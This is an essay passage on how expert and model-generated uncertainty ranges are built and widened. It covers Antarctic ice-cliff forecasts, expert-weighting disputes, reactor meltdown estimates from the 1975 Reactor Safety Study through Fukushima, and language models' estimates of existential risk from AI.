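Research since 2018 has made a rapid collapse of ice cliffs look less likely this century. Jeremy Bassis and his co-authors modeled the breaking and flow of ice together and found that stretching and thinning can moderate a collapse, as can broken ice trapped in front of the cliff (University of Michigan, *Collapse may not always be inevitable for marine ice cliffs*, 2021).

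In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to Marine Ice Cliff Instability during the 21st Century* (2024), Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues tested the idea of ice-cliff collapse on Thwaites Glacier. Earlier projections of such collapse had all come from a single model with a simple rule for when cliffs fail. Morlighem and colleagues put a more physically based rule into three models and simulated the loss of the glacier's floating ice shelf. Thwaites retreated no further this century in any of them. Without its shelf, the glacier flowed faster, which thinned its front and lowered the cliff before it could fail. The result was similar when they simulated losing the shelf fifty years from now.

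That doesn't make the glacier safe, Morlighem stresses in a Scientific American essay. The simulations concern ice cliffs in one part of Antarctica, and Thwaites can still retreat in other ways. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration considers a full collapse unlikely in the next few decades but expects the glacier to retreat further and faster during this century and the next. Researchers expected Thwaites's eastern ice shelf to break up in 2026, according to Developments Today's *Thwaites is approaching another dangerous threshold*. Van de Wal and colleagues (2022), who made their own high-end estimates, consider the timing of such break-ups more important than the instabilities that earlier work emphasised.

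Evidence about ice cliffs at Thwaites seems to justify only a limited cut to the panel's upper tail. The panel had not fully accepted the ice-cliff hypothesis. Its Antarctic figures lie between those of a model with ice-cliff collapse and one without it, and its median is closer to the one without. Much of the gap between the panel and the models also comes from Greenland, and the Thwaites evidence is no reason to lower that figure. With high emissions, the top of the panel's likely range for Greenland is 59 cm, compared with 18 cm for the models. For Antarctica it is 56 cm, compared with 34 cm.

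In the worst tenth of the panel's 5°C outcomes, the ice sheets add an average of 194 cm to sea level, about 134 cm of it from Antarctica. This part of the forecast has lost some of its support, so the 95th percentile of 178 cm is probably somewhat too high.

A small change in the probability an expert gives a disaster can move the 95th percentile a long way. Suppose ice sheets will ordinarily add about 40 cm to sea level, with a standard deviation of 20 cm, but would add about 150 cm, with a standard deviation of 30 cm, in a collapse. If an expert gives the collapse a 10% chance, the 95th percentile is 150 cm. If new evidence lowers that chance to 3%, the 95th percentile falls to 81 cm, although a 3% chance of collapse is still alarming. Panels could avoid this problem by stating the probability of a collapse separately from the size of the rise.

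The experts' views also weren't independent of the models. Rob DeConto, who co-developed the ice-cliff model, was on the panel, and so were two of Morlighem's co-authors, Helene Seroussi and Hilmar Gudmundsson. Any panel drawn from a small field will have this problem. The published scores identify the experts only by number, so readers can't tell whose view of ice cliffs got the most weight.

### The dispute over weighting

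The choice of weights can matter as much as the physics. In a trial before the 2018 workshops, nine experts estimated the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 with 3°C of warming. The 95th percentile was 112 cm with equal weights and 72 cm with performance weights, which gave only two of the nine experts any influence. Including the connections between ice sheets raised the performance-weighted figure to 79 cm.

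The most basic objection is that the test may measure the wrong skill. Someone who gives good ranges for last year's Icelandic ice loss may have no special insight into a collapse that nobody has seen. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, acknowledge that organisers consult experts precisely when there are no data to check them against.

Another objection is that high scores may be luck. Suppose all twenty members of a panel give 90% intervals that contain the true value only 70% of the time. On 16 questions, about two of them will still capture the true value at least 14 times by chance. An analyst who gives all the weight to the two best scorers could be choosing the luckiest members of a panel whose intervals are all equally prone to being too narrow.

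In reply, Cooke tests whether luck could explain the differences between experts. He randomly reshuffles a real panel's answers among its members a thousand times. If the experts differ only by luck, the real panel should look like a typical reshuffled one. Across 58 panels, the real ones differed from the reshuffled ones far more than chance would explain. On one measure, the odds against such a result arising by chance were hundreds of billions to one. He estimates that the experts may be interchangeable in a fifth to a quarter of the panels. He adds that equal weighting isn't neutral, because it assumes that the experts are interchangeable in every panel.

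This is good evidence that some people are consistently better at test questions. It doesn't show whether they are better at questions about the next century, because the reshuffled answers all come from the test.

It is harder to establish whether the weights improve the combined forecast. In 53 of the same 58 studies, performance weights gave a better combined score than equal weights. But the analysts had used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results, which favours performance weights. Cross-validation is a fairer check because the analyst sets the weights using some of the test questions and scores the forecast on the rest.

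In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested performance weighting on held-out questions from 33 studies. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting had a better combined score for accuracy and narrowness than equal weighting in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Its statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was lower, so the gain came from narrower ranges. Cooke reports that a later, larger comparison found an overall difference that chance would produce less than once in five million times, but that comparison also used a score that rewards narrow ranges.

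A much narrower range may justify a small loss of accuracy in ordinary decisions, but it is harder to justify for a sea wall, because accuracy includes how often the truth lies above the 95th percentile. The evidence supports using the test to remove experts whose ranges are far too narrow, like expert D. There is much less evidence for giving most of the weight to the top one or two, so Bamber and colleagues' decision to keep eight experts seems wise. The dispute has also reached the ice-sheet studies, where de Vries and van de Wal proposed another way to combine the first panel's answers and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) published a reply defending their approach.

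### Discussion between two rounds

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which ecologists often use, relies on discussion rather than on weighting experts differently. Each expert first studies the question and answers alone. A facilitator then shows everyone the group's answers without names, and the experts discuss their evidence and clear up any differences in how they read the question. Each expert then gives a second estimate in private, and the facilitator combines these estimates, usually with equal weights.

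Experts can misread the questions. Bamber and colleagues had to discard the answers of one expert who had defined the three ice processes differently and another who had made a mistake about the baseline. Their panel saw preliminary results on the second day and could revise its answers, but few members did.

Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the IDEA protocol by having 76 people in eight groups forecast 14 quantities and events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than individuals' estimates, and both improved in the second round. As with advice from a model, though, agreement within a group justifies a narrower range only if its members had different evidence to share.

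The protocol also uses an unusual order of questions, asking experts for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally the probability that their range contains the truth. Asking for the best guess third makes experts less likely to set the ends of the range close to it. The last question asks them to judge a range they have already given, which people do better in laboratory studies than producing a range for a fixed confidence level.

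The facilitator must then convert every range to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a range of 20 to 120 cm with a best guess of 50 cm, and is 70% sure of it. The usual rule multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, or about 1.29, which gives a 90% interval of about 11 to 140 cm. On a bell curve the right multiplier is 1.59, which puts the upper end at 161 cm, 21 cm higher. The gap would be larger if the expert had a collapse in mind. For dangers like this one, it is safer to ask for the 95th percentile directly, as Cooke does.

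## How much wider should a range be because the model itself may be wrong?

The ice-sheet panels knew which disaster the models had left out, but a model can also be wrong in a way that nobody has noticed. Experts can't correct such an error directly, but they can estimate the chance that the model's reasoning is unsound, or widen its range by as much as similar ranges have needed in the past. Reactor engineers have faced this problem for decades. In 1975 they published a detailed estimate of the chance of a meltdown, when no reactor of the type they studied had ever had one, and several reactors have melted down since.

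### The chance that the reasoning is unsound

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's reasoning is sound. The full chance has two parts:

chance of disaster = (chance if reasoning is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if reasoning is unsound × chance that it is unsound)

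Suppose the report's reasoning has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in 10 million to the total risk, while the possibility that the reasoning is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is about a hundred times the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation wouldn't help, because the total would still be about one in 10 million even if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

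A 90% interval can't convey a 0.1% chance that the model's reasoning is wrong. Both ends of the interval stay at one in a billion, even though that chance makes the average risk a hundred times higher.

The correction matters most for very small probabilities. If a model gives a 10% chance of disaster, a one in 1,000 chance that the model is flawed hardly changes that estimate. If a model gives an event a probability close to 100%, allowing for a flaw lowers it.

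Ord and colleagues argue that one in 1,000 is an optimistic estimate of how often scientific arguments contain serious flaws. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical analysis suggests that the retraction rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even in hospitals, where a miscalculated dose can kill, staff get drug doses wrong 1 to 2% of the time.

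The theory behind a calculation, or the model that applies the theory, can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they predicted.

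One such flaw affected a safety case for the RHIC, a particle collider in New York State. Physicists had argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that this evidence was weaker than it looked, because any observer would find that their own planet had survived, even if such collisions often destroyed planets.

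### Are the inputs only guesses?

An obvious objection is that nobody can measure the chance of a flaw, let alone the chance of disaster if there is one, and different guesses give very different answers. In their example, Ord and colleagues set the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in 1,000, which makes the total a thousand times the report's figure. If they had chosen one in a million, the total would be only twice the report's figure.

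But anyone who uses the report's figure unchanged is also guessing, because they treat the second part of the sum as zero. *Probing the Improbable* therefore recommends crude estimates over none. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how society assesses large risks, adds that risk managers routinely rely on imprecise and contested judgements. When they must decide whether to act, they have nothing better to use.

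Ord and colleagues also worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument times the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 such arguments had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without further argument.

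That seems too demanding. A flaw in a safety argument only removes one reason to believe there is no danger, so the chance of disaster given a flaw should be whatever a reasonable person would have believed without the argument. For an experiment that resembles natural events, that chance could well be far below 0.15%. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the RHIC argument, they estimated a risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier limit of two in a billion.

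The formula is more useful for identifying which figures not to trust. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote the LHC's black-hole analysis, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that the reasoning behind such a number is wrong must be vastly greater than the number itself.

Adding a second, independent argument can reduce the risk from a flaw much more than refining the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider has three layers. First, any black holes it produced should evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth, which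 has survived. Third, if they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, black holes made by cosmic rays would have consumed old dense stars by now, unless the process was very slow. These layers share some physics, so multiplying their chances of failure would overstate the protection.

Critics also worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel. That reply works only when the action has no plausible way to cause the disaster, so it doesn't apply to reactors.

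### Widening by past errors

In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994), the physicist Alexander Shlyakhter proposed a method that relies less on guesswork. He compared old measurements with newer, much more precise ones and divided each difference by the old measurement's stated standard error. In 1961, for example, physicists gave the mass of the electron as 0.510976 MeV, with a standard error of 0.000007. The 1990 value was 0.510999, a difference of 3.3 standard errors. If errors followed a bell curve, one that large would occur about once in a thousand measurements.

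In three sets of data from particle and nuclear physics, 15 to 30% of old values differed from later values by more than two standard errors, instead of the expected 5%. Differences of more than four standard errors were about 700 times as common as they would be under a normal distribution. Shlyakhter found even larger errors in United Nations population projections and US energy projections when he treated the range between the low and high figures as a 68% interval.

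He explains the pattern by supposing that researchers understate their standard errors by varying amounts. A mixture of narrow and wide bell curves has much fatter tails than a single one. On his curve for physical measurements, a 95% interval extends 3.8 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, so it is about twice as wide. For population and energy projections, the interval should be about four times as wide. The multipliers increase with the confidence level. On the same curves, 99% intervals should be about 2.2 times as wide for measurements and five times as wide for projections.

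Even these factors may be too small for catastrophic risks. Shlyakhter dropped misses of ten or more standard deviations to exclude major mistakes, which left only 114 of the 164 national population projections. That may be sensible for forecasts of ordinary growth, but a safety analyst is worried about those major mistakes.

A single factor also treats all experts alike. In *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002) fitted corrections to individual records, using seven experts' estimates of how many objects had gone into orbit each year. One expert's 90% intervals had missed 18 of 26 outcomes. The fitted correction cut his central estimates by more than half, doubled the width of the lower side of his ranges, and widened the upper side nearly eightfold. His next interval, 572 to 865 objects, became 2 to 1,490. For a new expert with no record, a correction based on the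 other experts' errors turned a range of 400 to 500 into one of 38 to 1,202.

The statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1971 that experts who suspect someone is adjusting their answers may adjust them in return. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong counterargument, though they think most experts would prefer to be calibrated. Shlyakhter recommends stating any widening factor separately so that readers can reverse it.

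Forecasters with a long record can replace the original range with one built from past errors. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2016) did this for the US government's energy projections in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Improve Energy Forecasting*. Bell curves fitted to past errors forecast later outcomes better than the government's scenarios did.

*Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* reports a test on death counts in 23 countries from 2016 to 2018. In winter, when deaths are hardest to predict, a model's own 95% intervals contained 85% of outcomes. Intervals built from past forecast errors contained 89% under the better of two methods, and also had the better interval score. But none of those winters included a pandemic, so these intervals would have been little use in 2020, and there are no past errors to use for an accident that has never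 happened.

### What widening does to the average risk

Analysts often give small probabilities a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve. The best guess is the median, and the range extends above and below it by the same factor. If the 95th percentile is *k* times the median, then

s = ln(k) / 1.645

mean = median × e^(s² / 2)

The next table applies this to a best guess of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The last column assumes 100 reactors.

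| 95th percentile divided by median | Mean divided by median | Mean yearly chance per reactor | Expected meltdowns in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no uncertainty) | 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1 in 12,400 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1 in 7,500 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 8.5 | 1 in 2,400 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 in 400 | 25 |

The best guess is the same in every row, but the expected number of meltdowns rises fiftyfold because the true rate can exceed the best guess by far more than it can fall below it. A rate thirty times the best guess would add far more meltdowns than a rate one-thirtieth of it would avoid.

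Widening a range from a factor of 10 to a factor of 30 more than triples the expected harm if the best guess stays the same, though the expert may think of it as a modest admission of ignorance. If the expert believes the old average was right, the best guess has to fall to about a third of its previous value. A panel should therefore decide whether to keep the best guess or the average.

The higher averages also depend on a part of the distribution that nobody has examined. When the 95th percentile is 30 times the median, about two-thirds of the mean comes from the 5% of probability above the 95th percentile. Another curve could have the same median and 95th percentile but a very different mean.

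### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957, US officials asked experts how likely a severe reactor accident was and reported a chance of around one in a million per reactor-year. They conceded that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Fifteen years later, the government hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, to lead a proper calculation, which took 60 people three years.

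The team had no meltdowns to count, so it used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. By combining failure rates for pumps, valves and operators, the team could estimate the probability of a meltdown.

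The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. It gave uncertainty factors of 1/5 and 5 for accident probabilities, which implies a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. For the 100 reactors the US expected to have by 1980, the central estimate meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. By the study's calculations, most core melts would harm few people, and someone living near a reactor had a one in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

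The summary also discussed the risk if the country had 1,000 reactors by 2000. It argued that simply multiplying the risk by 1,000 would be wrong because later reactors would be safer. That was a reasonable expectation, but the uncertainty factors did not test it.

### The Lewis panel and Three Mile Island

After criticism from scientists and Congress, the commission appointed a seven-member review panel, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included critics and defenders of the study. The panel praised the method, but Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the central estimates were too high or too low.

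The study's clearest example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred affected every rod, all three would fail once in a million. The study used the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher.

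Ord's formula would give the ordinary average if the two models were equally likely to be right. Lewis and colleagues described the same rule thirty years earlier, which is to multiply each model's result by the chance that the model is right and add the products. They wrote that the arbitrariness of the study's procedure "boggles the mind".

The panel found other reasons for a wider range. The team had examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences. It had also treated the risk from fires and earthquakes as negligible, and the panel was not convinced. Some errors overstated the risk, since the team did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as operators had done during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

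The panel said that a factor of 5 was too small but did not have time to produce a better one. The factor matters because widening a lognormal distribution around the same median raises its mean. If the right factor was 30 and the study's median was sound, the mean risk was about five times what the published range implied. Lewis and colleagues also noted that some readers had mistaken the study's medians for means, and so thought it predicted fewer accidents than it did.

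The nuclear industry agreed that the range was too narrow but wanted to lower its centre. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study's mean was too high, most likely by a factor of 12, and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

On 18 January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare accident types or reactor designs, but could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for a decision. The commission did not replace the study's range with a wider one, so for the time being it had no official figure for the chance of a meltdown that it was willing to rely on.

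Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its normal water supply failed, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The study had ranked small leaks, interruptions to normal operation and human error among the main sources of risk. Months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation did not reflect that ranking.

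So the study was a good guide to how a meltdown might happen, but a weaker guide to how often. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. The chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 2.5% at the study's central estimate of the meltdown rate and 12% at the upper end of its range. One accident therefore favours the upper end by nearly five to one, though this is limited evidence from a short record.

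### Expert panels and the next set of ranges

The commission's next major study, NUREG-1150, covered five American plants and was published in final form in 1990, after drafts in 1987 and 1989. *Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events* explains that the analysts convened expert panels for questions that fault trees, data and simulations could not answer. Unlike Cooke's method, the study gave the experts' distributions equal weight. The analysts then ran the whole calculation many times with different values drawn from the combined distributions. The experts therefore revised the uncertain inputs rather than the final range.

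The upper ends of the resulting 90% intervals were ten to a hundred times their lower ends. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also warned readers to treat any frequency below one in 100,000 with caution, because the analysis might have left out some kinds of accident. The median for Grand Gulf, in Mississippi, was below that level, at about one in a million. The warning is an informal version of Ord's argument that, below some point, the chance of an omission matters more than the calculated risk.

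The two plants that Rasmussen's team had studied, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, now had lower medians, though the old and new ranges overlapped. At Surry, analysts had discovered that the seals on the cooling pumps could fail, which raised the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold. But the plant had since connected the safety systems of its two reactors so that each could back up the other, which more than offset the added risk.

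These ranges covered only failures that began inside the plant. For Surry, the average estimated chance of core damage from such failures was about one in 25,000 a year. Analysts calculated the earthquake risk separately, using two sets of estimates of how often strong shaking would occur. The average chance of core damage from earthquakes was one in 8,600 a year using a government laboratory's estimates and one in 40,000 using the industry's. The difference between these two averages was larger than the entire average risk from failures inside the plant.

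The laboratory's version also illustrates the lognormal arithmetic with real figures. Its 95th percentile was about 29 times its median, and its mean was nearly eight times the median. Earthquakes seemed a smaller danger than internal failures when judged by the median, about one in 67,000, but were nearly three times as large a danger when judged by the mean.

Critics doubted that later assessments had fixed the omissions. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, plant owners' risk studies assumed that ageing causes no damage and that the steel vessel around the core cannot fail, even though brittle steel had forced one plant to close. Expert panels can't widen a range to cover such possibilities if the analysts never ask about them.

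### The record after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant from the power grid, and a tsunami then flooded nearly all of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. They were closely related in design to those at Peach Bottom, where NUREG-1150 had found that a total loss of power was the main danger from internal failures. The report rated that danger as low partly because Peach Bottom had four diesel generators shared between its reactors.

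If four generators each have a 2% chance of failing when needed, and they fail independently, all four will fail about once in 6 million attempts. But a flood can disable all of them at once, so the true chance of losing all four is close to the chance of the flood. The Lewis panel had criticised the same mistake, assuming that failures are independent, in the study of control rods.

By then the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, enough to compare their record with the 1975 range of one in 100,000 to one in 4,000, though the result depends on what one counts.

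| What to count | Number | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, without Chernobyl and reactors of its design | 2 | 14,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Melted cores in the United States | 1 | 3,700 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Melted cores in the same three accidents | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 |
| The same, plus four partial melts at early power reactors | 9 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,600 |

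The first two rates are inside the range, and the other three are above it. The 1975 figure was a rate per reactor, so it should be compared with the number of melted cores. But the three cores that melted at Fukushima had a common cause, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence about that rate.

Those who leave out Chernobyl argue that its Soviet design was less stable than Western ones and lacked a full containment building, and that its operators had disabled safety systems for a test. Others would reply that operators can break rules anywhere. Leaving it out makes a low accident rate more plausible. If the true rate were one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more independent accidents in 14,500 reactor-years, the count with Chernobyl, would be 4%. Without Chernobyl, the chance of two or more in 14,000 would be 16%.

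People argued over the denominator long before Fukushima. *WASH-1400* (1981), named after the code number of the 1975 study, compared that study's prediction with the record of American reactors, then of all the world's reactors, and then of those plus the US Navy's. Adding naval reactors lengthens the record considerably, but Lewis and colleagues had questioned whether naval experience applied to commercial plants.

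Defenders of the older studies can also reasonably say that Fukushima isn't a fair test because the 1975 team studied American reactors. Their objection that the main NUREG-1150 ranges excluded earthquakes and floods is weaker, because people who read "one in 20,000" wanted to know the chance of a meltdown from any cause. If analysts exclude every accident whose cause the model left out, they can never learn from the record that the model left out too much. Including earthquakes and fires brings Surry's average much closer to the world's record, to between about one in 13,000 and one in 6,000, depending on the earthquake estimates.

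The range also looks worse if we judge it just after a disaster. By the mid-2020s, the world's reactors had run for more than 20,000 reactor-years in total, with no further meltdowns, which lowers the rate to about one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years and one accident per 6,700.

With hindsight, a factor of 10 instead of 5 would have been about right. It would have given a range from one in 200,000 to one in 2,000, which contains every rate in the table except the last. The average would have been one in 7,500, close to the rate of accidents so far. In 1978 the Lewis panel had no record of meltdowns from which to calculate that factor.

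## What happens when the range for AI catastrophe comes from a language model?

Reactor analysts could eventually compare their ranges with a few meltdowns, but there is no outcome to compare with a range for AI catastrophe, in which advanced AI kills everyone or permanently takes control of the future away from humanity. Researchers have therefore asked people for their best judgement, and recently they have begun asking language models as well. The models' answers are easy to obtain and very similar to one another. Experts have hardly begun to revise them, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that a revision had improved them.

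### One answer from 241 models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), 241 language models from 33 developers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a question taken from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model gave a best estimate and a 90% interval. The 3,330 queries cost about $35.

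| | Language models (2026) | AI researchers (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Number who answered | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5 to 15.8% | 0 to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The range of 3.5 to 15.8% describes only how far apart the models' best estimates were. It has no stated probability of containing the true risk, so reading it as a 90% interval would be a mistake.

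Kauk also varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. More reasoning barely moved their best estimates, but it raised the upper ends of their intervals. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper end was 2.7 percentage points higher on average at the maximum setting and 1.5 points lower with no reasoning.

Whether that upward skew raises the estimated danger depends on whether the model's "best estimate" is a median or an average, which the prompt didn't specify. If it is a median, stretching the upper end raises the average chance of catastrophe, as it did in the reactor calculations. If it is an average, the chance is still about 10% and only the stated uncertainty has grown.

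More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Price is a rough guide to capability, so more capable models may give higher estimates, but the study can't separate capability from other differences in training. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates varied less, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for models released since March 2026 and 5.5 for earlier ones.

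### Why the agreement is weak evidence

If the 241 answers were independent and unbiased, the standard error of their average would be 4.6 divided by the square root of 241, or 0.3 percentage points, which gives a 90% interval of 9.7 to 10.7%. It isn't credible that anyone knows the chance of human extinction to within half a percentage point.

The rule for combining two forecasts, used earlier for the hydrologist and the flood model, extends to any number of them. If *n* equally accurate forecasts have errors with correlation *r*, they are worth as much as this many independent ones:

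effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation of errors | What 241 forecasts are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 241 independent forecasts |
| 0.05 | 18.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

Nobody knows the correlation for this question, but it is probably high. Developers train their models on much of the same text, including published polls about AI risk and possibly the survey question itself. They also use similar methods to shape how the models answer. In Kauk's data, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and more models may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

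The spread among the models' estimates reflects only the errors they do not share, so a narrow spread is not evidence against a shared error. If the published estimates are all too low, the estimates from hundreds of models that learned from them will be too low as well. The closer agreement among newer models could come from better knowledge or, equally, from more overlap in what they learned.

Differences between repeated runs of the same model, at the same setting, accounted for nearly half the variation in single answers, which is why Kauk averaged five runs. Someone who asks one chatbot once and gets 7% or 14% has learned little about how that model differs from the others.

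If every chatbot gives a figure of 10%, a reader who sees only those answers won't know that some researchers put the risk at zero and others at 70% or more. People also tend to absorb a machine's level of certainty, so an expert who consults a model first may give a narrower range than the evidence supports. Researchers could test whether the 10% comes from published estimates by training a model without them and asking it the same question.

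### Intervals with known answers

Even the best model's 90% intervals contained the true answer only 79.1% of the time on Qin and Andriushchenko's news questions, which, unlike questions about catastrophe, have answers to check against. When the prompt did not mention 90%, this coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and both models' interval scores were over 50% worse. A risk analyst who asks a model for "a plausible range" should therefore expect a narrower one than if they had stated a confidence level.

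Extra reasoning improved coverage for some models. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%. This gives some reason to prefer the ranges that models produce after long reasoning, but it doesn't show that the higher upper bounds in Kauk's study are more accurate.

The models' intervals did worse where a catastrophe analyst would most need them. Qin and Andriushchenko tested three models at stated levels of 80, 90 and 95%, and coverage for all three fell further below the stated level as that level rose, so the intervals that should have covered more of the tail were the least reliable. Coverage across all the models also fell from about 86% on questions where a model searched for news once to 65% where it searched five times. The extra searches probably didn't cause the drop, since models search more when a question is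 hard. An unprecedented catastrophe is harder to forecast than anything in these questions, and no articles report the answer.

### Splitting an attack into factors

One way to use a language model is to ask it for the parts of a risk instead of the whole. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt the methods of reactor analysts to AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then apply the approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each they calculate

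expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the analysts divide it into steps, estimate the chance of completing each step given that the previous one succeeded, and multiply the results. They first use incident reports and other security data to estimate a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help.

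Experts then estimate how each factor would change if the attackers had AI at a given level of ability. The analysts define that level by the hardest task on a standard test that the AI can reliably solve. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, had ten factors and five levels of ability, so each expert had to give fifty best guesses with ranges.

Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware scenario, following the IDEA protocol. The researchers also created five simulated experts by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 with descriptions of specialists from different backgrounds. The simulated experts supplied all the AI-related estimates for the other eight scenarios, a task that would have taken human panels months.

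To get a total, a computer repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them, using a single expert's values each time. Mixing values from different experts would have made the final range too narrow, because one expert's high guesses would often have cancelled another's low ones. The table compares people with simulated experts on the ransomware scenario.

| | Human experts | Simulated experts |
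|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | The standard of comparison | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% away |
| Quantities, such as number of attackers | Wide disagreement, growing with AI's ability | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Disagreement within the group | Greater | Smaller |
| Matching width of range to uncertainty | Varied greatly between experts | Less consistent on average |
| Upper tail of total damage | Heavier as AI's ability rises | No clear pattern |
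| Total increase in risk | Larger, in places more than tenfold | Smaller |

The simulated and human experts' totals differed greatly even though their probabilities closely matched, because three of the four factors multiplied to get the total are quantities. If simulated experts put each quantity at half the human figure, their total would be one-eighth as large, even with identical probabilities of success.

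It isn't clear which group was nearer the truth. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper reports that the simulated experts were more doubtful than the human panel that an AI's skill at security puzzles would carry over to real attacks, and that doubt is reasonable. The human panel was also small, since only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part.

For each human expert, Murray and colleagues measured whether ranges were wider on questions where the expert's best guess was further from the group's average. An expert who knows no more than the others should be less certain when their guess differs from the group's. The correlation between width and distance ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly did. Simulated experts applied uncertainty less consistently. The correlation tests whether an expert's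 ranges are coherent, not whether they are calibrated, because the whole group could be wrong.

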